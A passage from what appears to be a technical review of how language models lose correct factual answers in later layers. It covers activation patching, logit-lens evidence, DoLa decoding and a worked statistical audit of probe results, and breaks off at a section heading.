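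The data fit this explanation. The edits were smaller for the readable member of the pair in every model. Ruscio and Thompson recorded support directly in the Qwen3 models, and the readable answers there had more support. But the researchers don't claim to have found the cause. The pairs were only roughly matched, and in the eight main models they linked the readings to the failures by question text, which could mix up repeated questions. The Qwen3 runs used a unique identifier for each record and showed a similar pattern, with a clear difference in three of the five models.

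So the lower rate doesn't mean that readable answers are harder for the model to produce. The comparison shows that this edit works whether or not the answer was readable, so it can't test whether the model had retrieved the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe this limit more generally in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An intervention supports a claim about how that edit changes the output on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found the mechanism behind the behaviour.

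The full answers are another reason for caution. Ruscio and Thompson edited only the first generation step, then let the main models continue. The right first token appeared in more than 80% of the failures, but the whole answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%. Different answers can share a first token. Even a correct continuation is not always evidence of recall, because the token supplied by the edit is also a hint.

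The edit contributed to these full answers. Ruscio and Thompson also blocked tokens without letters or digits at the first step of patched generation, which might by itself have helped a model that was about to print a comma. But in the Qwen3 models, the block alone corrected only 1.5% to 5.0% of the same failures, compared with 20.7% to 37.1% when they added the edit.

### Copying a state from a successful phrasing

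In activation patching, the researcher finds a phrasing of the question that the model answers correctly, saves part of the model's internal state from that run, and copies it into a run that fails. The researcher doesn't have to write in the answer's direction by hand. Ruscio and Thompson used four prompt formats and kept the question the same in each. One used the labels "Question" and "Answer" after a line of instructions, another shortened the labels to "Q" and "A", and the other two ended with "Answer:" or "The answer is".

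For each pair of successful and failing formats, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from the successful run into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the network, and let the remaining layers run. This recovered the correct first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of the failing runs across the eight main models. Copying a state from a successful run on a different question recovered it in 0% to 12.0%.

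These rates are based on only 18 to 45 usable pairs per model, found by searching 500 questions for each. Qwen2.5 3B had the fewest pairs, and its 55.6% is 10 recoveries out of 18. Its difference from the other-question control was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though the difference was significant in the other seven models. The Qwen3 runs had 60 pairs per model and gave similar results, with recovery rates of 66.7% to 90.0% for the same question and 0% to 23.3% for a different one.

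The pairs also include only questions that the model had already answered correctly in one format, so its ordinary output had given evidence of knowledge before any patching. That evidence is modest, since a model with four attempts can sometimes guess right. The results don't cover the great majority of failures, for which the search found no successful format to copy from.

The patch locates the difference between success and failure. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that copying a state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the output needs two components, restoring only one does nothing, but damaging either one breaks the output. If either component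 can produce the output alone, restoring one is enough and damaging one has no effect.

They also point out that a state copied from a late layer reflects everything the successful run has computed up to that point. If that run had already computed "Ottawa" by three quarters of the way through the network, the patch may just copy "Ottawa" into the failing run. Recovery would then show only that the last quarter of the network can output an answer once it has one, not that the failing run had retrieved the answer.

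Whether the copied state already contains the answer seems to depend on the model. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied last-position states from prompts such as "capital of Japan" into runs on prompts such as "capital of France", and recorded the layer at which the receiving run switched to "Tokyo". In Llama 3.2 3B, the switch began to happen regularly at layer 18 of 28. Ruscio and Thompson patch that model at layer 21, so their patch probably carries the answer. In Qwen2.5 3B, they patch at layer 27 of 36, but the switch began only at layer 32.

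According to Agarwal, the last position at that depth in Qwen mostly carries the relation, such as "capital of", and the later layers apply it to whatever subject the receiving prompt names. The patch could therefore help a failing run by giving the later layers a clearer signal of which relation to apply. That would fit the lower recovery rate in Qwen2.5 3B, but the instruction-tuned version of the same model reached 80%, and 18 pairs are too few to confirm or rule out this explanation.

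This also weakens the control. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that the useful information in the copied state is specific to the fact, because states from other questions hardly helped. But they didn't match those questions by relation. A state from a question about someone's occupation could fail because it makes the model look up an occupation instead of a capital. A state from a question about another country's capital would be a stricter control. Cárdenas Piepereit used a similar control in the object-naming experiments, copying in the description of a closely related object as well as descriptions of unrelated ones.

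The more states a researcher copies, the less a successful patch shows about what the failing run contained. Cárdenas Piepereit found only weak information about an object's name when copying a single position halfway through the network. Copying the states at every token of the description had a clearer effect, but this comes close to giving the model the description itself.

### A patch that can't supply the answer

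A patch is better evidence of stored knowledge if the copied state cannot contain the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, built such a test with invented countries and capitals. They trained Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, on statements such as "The capital of X is Y". It then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never completed the list item "- Capital of X:" correctly.

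They then ran the list prompt and replaced the state at its last position, at layer 4, with a state from the statement form. The table shows how often the model went on to give the right capital:

| Source of the copied state | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No patch | 0.0% |
| Same country's capital | 96.3% |
| Another country's capital | 95.1% |
| A country's currency | 94.6% |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4% |
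| Random vector of the same size | 0.0% |

A state copied from a prompt about another country can't supply the capital of X, so the capital must come from the model's parameters, and the name of the country from the failing prompt. Unlike the edit that raises the answer's support, this patch doesn't require knowing the correct answer. When Jang and colleagues did the reverse and copied the list prompt's state into the statement prompt, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 2.3%, so the statement prompt's own state was necessary as well as sufficient.

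The patch works so early in the network that it probably changes whether the model retrieves the capital at all, not which retrieved answer it outputs. These failures therefore look like cases where the prompt doesn't elicit a stored fact, which makes them weaker evidence about dropped answers. Ending the list item with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy to 94.8%, almost as high as the patch did.

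Facts that a model learned from ordinary text may behave differently. Jang and colleagues taught the model every fact in one fixed sentence, which makes extreme dependence on wording more likely. They also patched only facts that the model could already complete in that sentence. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained in the same way, the list prompt worked 60.3% of the time without a patch. But researchers could use the same design on real errors. If a model fails on Canada's capital in one format, they could copy in an early state from a question about Finland's capital that the model answers correctly and see whether "Ottawa" appears.

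### Removing the answer's direction

These patches don't show whether the signal that made an answer readable affects the output. To test that, Ruscio and Thompson took 60 logit-lens-readable failures per model. They removed the part of the state that pointed in the correct answer's direction, at the layer where the lens read that answer most strongly. This lowered the answer's final margin against the rival by 1.4 to 3.5 logits in the eight main models. Removing an equally large part in a random direction changed the margin by less than 0.1 logits.

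The readable signal therefore contributes to the final score. In these failures the answer already scored too low to be selected, and without the signal it would have been further behind. As with the matched pairs, the failures in the main models were selected using question text, and that selection needs rechecking, but the Qwen3 runs gave similar drops of 1.6 to 3.8 logits.

It's less clear that later layers use the signal. The logit lens reads an intermediate state along the same direction that the unembedding uses at the end, and layers only add to the residual stream. So whatever the researcher removes at layer 20 will also be missing from the final state, unless a later layer puts it back. The margin would fall even if no later layer used the signal. Removing a random direction as a control can't rule this out, because that direction barely overlaps with the answer's.

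The layer where the lens reads the answer most clearly may also be a poor guide to where an intervention will work best. Ruscio and Thompson copied the state at that layer from a run with a successful format into a run with a failing one. This recovered 28 to 85 percentage points more answers than copying a state from a different question. But copying from the same successful run at a random layer between 40% and 90% of the depth worked nearly as well, with no significant difference in any of the eight models.

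A researcher could use path patching to test whether later layers respond to the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this method as limiting a patch's effect to one chosen component. The researcher would remove the answer's direction only from the input to one later block, and leave it in the stream that reaches the unembedding. If the margin still fell, that block must have been using the signal to support the answer. If the margin rose, the block had been using it to push the answer down.

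## Where in the network a correct answer is lost

Researchers have traced lost answers to several depths, from the early MLP blocks that process the subject to the last layer before the output. Each kind of loss produces a distinct pattern in the layer-by-layer readings, though much of the evidence comes from only a few models. A pattern alone doesn't prove an error, because some late drops are normal even when the model answers correctly.

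### Enrichment and extraction failures

Recall can fail at either of its two main steps, when the model enriches the subject's vector or when it extracts the answer. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, sorted more than 80,000 errors by the step that seemed to have gone wrong. The errors came from Llama 2 7B (the chat version), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on prompts such as "The capital city of France is". Yu and colleagues took the most probable capitalized token as the answer, so a comma or a lower-case "the" never counted as an error.

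For each error, they applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP block at the subject's last token and noted the best rank the correct answer reached at any layer. If that rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama 2 and the top 502 for the other two models), they assumed that enrichment had worked and called the error an extraction failure. Otherwise, they called it an enrichment failure.

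| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment failures, share of errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction failures, share of errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Most errors by Llama 2 and Pythia count as extraction failures because the correct answer reached the top 1% in at least one MLP output. The answer also reached the top 1% in the vast majority of correct predictions, so reaching it seems to be associated with successful recall.

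But the threshold is easy to pass. An answer ranked at random would have about a 27.5% chance of passing in at least one of the 32 layers if the layers were independent. The test also doesn't compare the right answer with wrong ones. If "Ottawa" ranks 300th at the token "Canada" and "Toronto" ranks fifth, the error counts as an extraction failure, even though the MLP blocks already ranked the wrong city higher. Something like this may be common. In extraction failures, the subject's starting vector was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one (1.69 against 1.17, averaged over the three models).

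GPT-J's result is also hard to explain. Yu and colleagues suggest that it has less general knowledge than the other models, yet it was slightly more accurate than Pythia. The logit lens may work less well on GPT-J's MLP outputs. Lv and colleagues found a clear case of this problem in GPT-2 small. When they applied the lens to the output of the second-to-last layer's MLP, both the country and its capital had a probability of about zero, but adding that output to the residual stream moved the capital ahead of the country.

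Yu and colleagues tested their classification with a variant of causal tracing. They added noise to the subject, kept only the noise that made the model rank the correct answer above its original wrong one, and swapped the outputs of single blocks between the noisy and original runs. Early MLP outputs at the subject mattered most in enrichment failures, and upper attention outputs at the last position mattered most in extraction failures. This supports a difference between the two groups, but noise can't add the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital to a model. It probably works by weakening whatever favoured Toronto, so the experiment is better evidence about where the wrong answer came from than about whether the right one was present.

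An answer can also fail to get from the subject's position to the position that produces the output. Agarwal copied early-layer states between prompts about different subjects. Copying the state at the subject's position changed the answer to match the new subject in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the state at the last position did so in about 2.4%. To test for an enrichment failure, a researcher therefore has to read the state at the subject's position, because finding nothing at the last position in an early layer is normal.

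### Ottawa in English, Toronto in Chinese

A model sometimes loses a correct answer when it has to respond in a language other than English. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in English at the intermediate layers, but the model output the Chinese word for Toronto.

The study examined this kind of error using 2,619 facts translated into 17 languages. It tested Llama 2 in the 12 languages that model supports and the 560-million-parameter BLOOM model in the seven it supports. The study analyzed errors only on facts that the model answered correctly in English, which is good evidence that the model had stored them.

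In Llama 2, the correct answer rose in the rankings from about layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From layer 28 of 32, the model shifted towards words in the question's language, and the wrong answer overtook the correct one during this shift. BLOOM showed a similar pattern, with the shift starting at layer 19 of 24. In individual Llama 2 examples, the correct English answer often ranked first in the middle-to-upper layers. In one of these examples, the model answered a Spanish question about the capital of the Netherlands with The Hague instead of Amsterdam.

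When Llama 2 answers correctly in Chinese, the probability of the English answer also falls after layer 28, because the model has to output a Chinese word. That drop is therefore not the error. In the failed case, the Chinese word for Toronto rises above the Chinese word for Ottawa. A researcher who tracked only the English "Ottawa" would see much the same curve whether the model answered correctly or not.

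Wang and colleagues then replaced the last layers with a linear map, estimated separately for each language from correct predictions. In Llama 2, a map starting at layer 30 raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 51.7%. The error rate fell by about 16% in Llama 2 and 15% in BLOOM, so most errors remained.

The improvement also doesn't prove that each corrected answer was present before the last layers. The map's slopes are averaged over examples from the same 20 types of question, so the map may do some of the lookup itself, like a Jacobian lens fitted on the test questions. Translating the top token at the starting layer, layer 30, gave an accuracy of only 13.9% in Llama 2, so a researcher can't recover most of the answers from that token alone. The test is partly unfair, because layer 30 is already in the middle of the change of language and a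 single token may be a fragment of a name.

This explanation applies only to prompts in languages other than English. If a model answers "Toronto" to the same question in English, a failed change of language can't have caused the error.

### The last layer's pull towards common tokens

In GPT-2, the final layer tends to make the correct capital less probable and common words more probable. Lv and colleagues traced this to both the attention heads and the MLP in that layer. Most attention heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, whatever the question. Some of them copy common tokens from there to the last position, including "the", "and" and the comma. When Lv and colleagues blocked attention to earlier positions in this layer, the capital's probability just before the last MLP rose from 13.4% to 31.7%.

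To study the MLP itself, they fitted its output as a weighted sum of the layer's attention outputs and incoming vector, plus a constant vector b. In GPT-2 small, b had a cosine similarity of 0.933 (where 1 means the same direction) with an "average token", which is the mean of all the unembedding rows weighted by word frequency:

w̄ = Σ_v f_v · w_v

Here w_v is the row for token v and f_v is the token's share of the text. Adding k · w̄ to the final vector raises the logit of token v by k · (w_v · w̄). Common tokens make up most of w̄, so their logits usually rise the most.

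Suppose that all rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that "the" makes up 5% of text, the comma 4%, and "Helsinki" and "Stockholm" almost none. With k = 40, the logit of "the" rises by 2.0 and that of the comma by 1.6, while those of the two cities barely change. If "Helsinki" had been ahead of "the" by 1.5, it would now be behind by 0.5. The sign of this pull is that common tokens gain on all the cities together while the order of the cities hardly changes.

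Since b is the same for every country in the test, it can't be a response to evidence for Helsinki in particular. It fits the GPT-2 Finland case, where "the" replaced "Helsinki" at the last layer. It explains a near-miss poorly, although it may slightly favor a more common city over a rarer one.

Subtracting b from the output of GPT-2 small raised the correct capital's probability from 15.5% to 25.9%, but the main text of Lv and colleagues' paper gives the starting figure as 5.5%. They report that the capital's probability falls across the last MLP, and in the unmodified model it had already fallen to 13.4% before that MLP. The unmodified output should therefore be below 13.4%, which fits 5.5%. The 15.5% is probably the probability after they had blocked the attention heads, in which case removing b accounts for only part of the total gain. They don't report how often the capital became the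 top token.

Lv and colleagues think the pull protects the model from large training losses. The training loss for a token is −log p, so it is very high when the model gives the actual next word almost no probability. Suppose a model gives "Helsinki" 90% and "the" 0.1%. Changing these to 80% and 10% raises the loss by 0.12 when the next word is "Helsinki" but lowers it by 4.6 when the next word is "the". The change lowers the average loss if "the" comes next more than about 2.5% of the time. In ordinary text, "the" often follows "is", so giving "the" a high probability can predict the text well even when it makes the model answer a factual question wrong.

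The prompt affects how easily a correct answer is lost. With "The capital of X is", GPT-2 small tended to output safe words such as "not". With "X's capital is", "located" was the top token at layer 9 in almost every case. Adding one or two worked examples made the capital appear in earlier layers and reduced the final drop.

The drop also appears outside the GPT-2 family, where removing the constant vector b helped too, but its explanation has been tested only on GPT-2 models. Lv and colleagues could not compare b with the average token in the other models because they lacked training-text frequencies for them, and they call the hypothesis anecdotal. In GPT-2 medium and large, the relevant part of b pointed from the correct answer towards the average token, with cosine similarities of 0.976 and 0.661. The similarity was relatively low in GPT-2 small.

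GPT-2's last layer may also be unusual. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) swapped the last two layers of several models. GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions, while Pythia models became highly uncertain. A researcher working on another model would therefore need to measure the last layer's pull in that model before using it to explain why the model outputs a comma.

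### Late suppression in letter counting

Late layers can also favour a habitual answer in tasks that don't involve recalling facts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct counts were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1".

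Probes at the end of the word recovered the correct letter count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, including for words whose letters the model went on to miscount. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so some of the information had not reached that position.

The study measured the late loss with the probability gap between the model's answer and the correct one:

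Δp = p(model's answer) − p(correct answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the last layer's attention heads and 8 at its MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the growth (7.5 points) came from the last MLP. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar patterns.

The paper describes these components as suppressing the correct answer, but the gap also grows when a component only raises the wrong one. The measurements cover only wrong answers, so the gap has to be positive at the output, and if both answers start near zero, it must grow somewhere in the network. Activation patching provides better evidence. Restoring one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a successful run made the result worse.

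The habit of answering "1" also suggests that the last layers may simply add a fixed preference for that answer, regardless of the correct count, much as GPT-2's last MLP does for common tokens. On a word with one matching letter, this preference would give the right answer and look helpful. The same could happen in factual recall, for example if a model often answers "politician" when asked about someone's occupation. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the same component makes the same answer more likely for unrelated subjects.

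### When pushing an answer down is correct

A model that lists several answers has to suppress the ones it has already given. In the lists of cities, songs and films that Yan and Jia studied, attention began at about layer 28 to lower the logits of answers already in the text. The MLP blocks, which had promoted all three answers until then, also began to lower the logits of those already given.

Suppose a model answering "Name a city in France" has already written "Paris" and is about to write "Lyon", which is also correct. The score for "Paris" rises in the middle of the network and falls near the end because the model is avoiding a repetition. The score of a dropped answer follows the same pattern, so a researcher who checks only whether "Paris" is a correct answer would mistake this for an error.

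Yan and Jia kept only lists in which all three answers were correct, which was about 70% of the lists of cities but only 10% to 15% of the lists of songs and films. Their results therefore don't show whether the same mechanism sometimes removes a correct answer by mistake. It plausibly could if a wrong city in the prompt shares its first token with the right one. For example, "Santa Ana" earlier in the text might lower the score of "Santa", and with it the score of "Santa Fe". A researcher can test this by removing the earlier name from the prompt and checking whether the score of "Santa" rises.

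Suppression is also common in single answers. Lv and colleagues found two attention heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small that mainly suppress the country's name, which is a wrong answer when the question asks for its capital. Blocking them left the capital's probability low. In the final layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, Lad and colleagues found more neurons (single units in the MLP blocks) that lower the probabilities of particular tokens than neurons that raise them. They suggest that these layers remove features that have become irrelevant and would add noise to the prediction.

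A peak followed by a fall therefore doesn't prove an error. To show that a late component causes errors, a researcher has to change it and count both the wrong answers the change corrects and the right answers it makes wrong. The probability of the correct capital can't provide that count, because it leaves out all the prompts on which the component was useful.

### Contrasting layers as a remedy

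If late layers add factual knowledge, subtracting an earlier prediction from the final one should bring that knowledge out. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, turned this idea into a way of generating text without retraining the model. At each step, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, within a chosen range of layers, and scores each token v by

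score(v) = log p_final(v) − log p_early(v)

It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is plausible at every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones. Suppose "Seattle" rises from 35% at an earlier layer to 40% at the final layer, and "Olympia" rises from 2% to 30%. Ordinary decoding outputs "Seattle" because its final probability is higher. DoLa scores each answer by the log of its final probability divided by its earlier one. "Seattle" scores log(0.40/0.35) = 0.13 and "Olympia" scores log(0.30/0.02) = 2.71, so DoLa outputs "Olympia".

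The method raised the share of answers to open-ended TruthfulQA questions that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in first-generation Llama models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. Chuang and colleagues found that it did not make a small GPT-2 model more factual, which they attribute to the model's size. They argue that the method needs a model that stores distinct knowledge in different layers.

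In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models and found little benefit outside the first Llama generation and Pythia. The table shows accuracy on two multiple-choice tests for the seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues report DoLa's results at its best settings for each model and test, which if anything favours the method.

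| Model | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA with DoLa | FACTOR | FACTOR with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |

They also found that the original study added up DoLa's scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour or penalize an answer for its length. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several correct answers, fixing this reduced the DoLa result for Llama 1 7B from 0.64 to 0.52, still well above the 0.41 without DoLa.

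Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa fails because its assumption about the layers is wrong. When they plotted the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. DoLa scores a token by the log of the ratio between its final and early probabilities, so it can't change the order of two tokens with the same early probability. For example, if "Olympia" goes from 0.01% to 30% and "Seattle" from 0.01% to 40%, their scores are log(3,000) = 8.0 and log(4,000) = 8.3, and DoLa still outputs "Seattle".

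DoLa makes this more likely because it chooses the layer that differs most from the output, and that layer has often hardly begun to predict anything. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that DoLa often picks the earliest layer available. The paper proposes comparing the output with that of a copy of the model that lacks certain layers but still makes informative predictions. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) still contrasts layers but uses attention to choose the earlier one.

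Choosing a different layer for DoLa won't necessarily recover a dropped answer. DoLa subtracts a token's log probability at the chosen layer from its log probability at the output, so it favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. If "Helsinki" falls from 40% to 10% while "the" rises from 10% to 30%, "Helsinki" scores −1.4 and "the" scores 1.1, which pushes the correct answer further down. Reversing the subtraction would favour "Helsinki", but it would also favour "Paris" when a model has already listed Paris and needs another French city.

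DoLa can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Yu and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B with Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When the model had got a question wrong, DoLa answered a reworded version correctly 27.0% of the time, about the same as a prompt with five worked examples (27.5%). But DoLa kept only 69.6% of the answers that had been right, compared with 91.7% with the five-example prompt.

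In many errors, there is also no correct answer for a contrast between layers to recover. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined confident errors, in which the model gave its wrong answer an average probability of at least 95% per token. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, DoLa removed 27 of 324 such errors (8.3%) while keeping 97.1% of correct answers. In more than 35% of confident errors in Mistral-7B, the correct first token ranked below 50th, and linear probes did not find it in the intermediate layers either.

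Huang and colleagues describe the correct token in these errors as suppressed, but its low rank is equally consistent with the model never having retrieved the answer. The winning token's lead did not help identify errors either. For both wrong and right confident answers, it stayed near zero for about the first 85% of the layers and then grew past 4 logits.

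## A worked audit of a small model's errors

The audit below follows one set of wrong outputs from the first sorting to a publishable claim. The model and the audit's numbers are invented, but figures credited to a named study are real.

A researcher tests a 32-layer model on questions from 16 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's birthplace. The model gets 400 questions wrong. Of these outputs, 120 begin with a non-answer token and the other 280 are near-misses.

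### From 400 errors to 320

The researcher first lets the model continue from the 120 non-answer tokens, and in 50 cases it then gives the right answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt produces correct answers in another 30. These 80 errors, a fifth of the original total, were formatting problems.

The worked examples change the prompt, so the researcher also has to rerun the 280 near-misses with these examples. If all 280 are still wrong, 320 failures remain in the same format, 40 of which still begin with a non-answer token.

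Skipping this step could have inflated the result. The model was about to give the right answer in many of the 80 cases, so a probe would probably have found it. The audit found readable answers in 96 of the 320 failures, or 30%. If answers had also been readable in 60 of the 80 cases, the researcher would have reported 156 out of 400, or 39%.

### The readable share and its interval

A trained probe reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt at each layer from 13 to 28, and scores the correct answer and eight decoys from the same relation. The researcher excludes the model's printed answer from the decoys because it has already outscored the correct answer at the output, so the correct answer would lose any comparison there that included it. In 96 of the 320 failures, the correct answer's best score across the 16 layers is higher than every decoy's best score.

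The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of failures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 320, the interval runs from 25% to 35%.

The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but is unreliable for small groups. If none of the 20 failures in one relation is readable, the simpler formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

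### Failures that are not independent

Wilson's formula treats the 320 failures as independent, but failures on the same relation share a question template and draw on the same pool of decoys, so they may tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to AI tests, divides the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

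Here m is the average number of failures per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 20 failures per relation and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 320 failures then carry about as much information as 110 independent ones, and the interval widens to run from 22% to 39%. This approximation shows how much a weak correlation can matter. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, warns that the error from ignoring groups can be enormous when the groups are large.

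Effects of this size occur in real evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

How results should be grouped for resampling depends on the claim. If the researcher asks about Canada's capital in four wordings, the four results should be grouped as one fact. To support a claim about relations the audit didn't test, the researcher has to resample whole relations. *KinyaMed* (2026) gives an extreme case, an evaluation set with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. Resampling those rows would show only how the score might change with more variations on the same nine sentences.

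Sixteen relations are few for this purpose. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that intervals adjusted for grouping can be unreliable in finite samples, and Bowyer and colleagues found them too narrow with little data. A Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly did better. The researcher should also report the rate for each of the 16 relations, since a few very high rates could produce a 30% average.

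### Subtracting the chance passes

One failure in nine (11%) would pass by chance. With the random-label probe as a control, 38 of the 320 failures (12%) pass.

Let s be the share of failures that carry a signal the real probe detects. All of these pass. Suppose the remaining failures, which have nothing to read, pass at the control's rate c. The observed share is then

p = s + (1 − s)c

Solving for s gives

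s = (p − c)/(1 − c) = (0.30 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.20

About 65 of the 320 failures carry a detectable signal, and about 31 of the 96 passes are due to chance, though the calculation doesn't identify which ones.

The result depends on the assumption that failures with no readable answer in the model's internal states pass at the control's rate. The real probe may pass them more often by chance, because it can favour common answers. Suppose it still passes 18% of the failures after the researcher removes the subject from each question. Using 18% as c lowers the corrected share to about 15%.

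This correction is a special case of one used for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the general version to language models that grade answers:

s = (p + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real signals the probe detects, and specificity is the share of cases without a signal that it correctly rejects. The audit's formula uses a specificity of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 1. If the probe missed half the real signals, the corrected share would be 0.18/0.38, or 47%. The 20% figure is therefore the share of failures with a signal this probe can detect, and the share with any signal at all could be higher.

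The control rate is also an estimate, so Lee and colleagues' interval includes the error in both the control and the main measurement. For the audit, it runs from about 14% to 27%. This interval treats the two rates as coming from separate samples, but here they come from the same failures. A better method is to resample whole relations and recompute both rates each time.

A control rate from one model may not suit another. Ruscio and Thompson's random-label rates ranged from 10.0% to 14.9%, which would correct an observed share of 30% to 22% and 18% respectively. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing a correction between models can reverse a comparison between them. In one test, the shared correction ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The risk is greater when the test barely separates real signals from empty cases,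 because the denominator of the correction formula is then small.

### Correcting for the search over layers

The audit takes the best score from 16 layers, but it does the same for the decoys, so the chance rate stays at one in nine. Identifying the best layer, or the first layer at which answers become readable, requires a further correction.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched more than 1,000 locations in Mistral 7B for internal patterns that matched the differences between demographic groups in survey data. For groups defined by race and religion, the best location had a correlation of 0.45 with the survey. When Robbani chose the location using one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. To measure what chance alone could produce, Robbani also shuffled the group labels many times and recorded the highest correlation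 across all locations for each shuffle.

Villuri and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the probe's layer using only the training structures. In Qwen3-0.6B, they arrived at layer 18 for all 30 training sets, so the choice hardly affected their result. The researcher can likewise choose the layer using some relations and report the probe's score on the others.

Finding the first readable layer is harder, because neighbouring layers have similar errors. A rule that requires the signal to pass a threshold at three layers in a row can still pick a layer too early, because a chance pass at one layer can repeat at the next. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested this rule on simulated data with 65 stages. They added a weak signal at stage 20, and the rule placed it at stage 1. Requiring five stages in a row gave the right answer.

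They then measured false alarms on a real protein-structure model with shuffled labels. The three-layer rule fired in 12% to 17% of the shuffles and the five-layer rule in 4% to 7%, against a target of 5%. Five layers may not be enough for another model, so researchers have to repeat the calibration for each one.

For each factual question, the researcher could pick one of the nine candidates at random and treat it as correct at every layer. Picking a new candidate at each layer would remove the similarity between neighbouring layers that causes the false alarms. The researcher would repeat this 100 times and use the 96th-lowest score at each layer as that layer's threshold. They would then count how often the random candidates satisfy the whole rule, testing each repetition against thresholds set by the other 99.

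### Applying the same test to the output

All 96 cases are dropped answers, but the correct answer may have lost in different ways, so the researcher ranks the same nine candidates by their final logits. In 60 of the 96 cases, the correct answer still scores higher than all eight decoys and lost only to something outside the list, such as the printed near-miss or a comma. The researcher can see this from the output scores without access to hidden states.

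In the other 36 of the 320 failures (11%, Wilson interval 8% to 15%), the correct answer ranked above its decoys at an intermediate layer but not at the output.

Even 36 is probably too many. About 31 of the 96 passes were due to chance, and an answer that passed by chance is unlikely to pass again at the output. If its chance of passing there is one in nine, about 27 of the 31 would fail the second test and be counted among the 36. That would leave only about nine answers, or 3% of the failures, that really lost a lead. The true number could be higher if the same answers tend to pass both tests by chance, for example because they are common words.

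Doubling the number of decoys to 16 would lower the chance rate to one in 17, which would eliminate only about half of the passes that occur by chance.

The two rankings also come from different methods, the probe at an earlier layer and the unembedding at the last. The probe may detect information that the unembedding doesn't use, in which case the correct answer would never have ranked first under the unembedding, even at the earlier layer. The researcher can check this by running the probe on the last layer and the logit lens on the earlier ones. If the probe still ranks the correct answer first at the last layer, the information survived and the apparent loss came from the change of method.

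### A causal test for the 36

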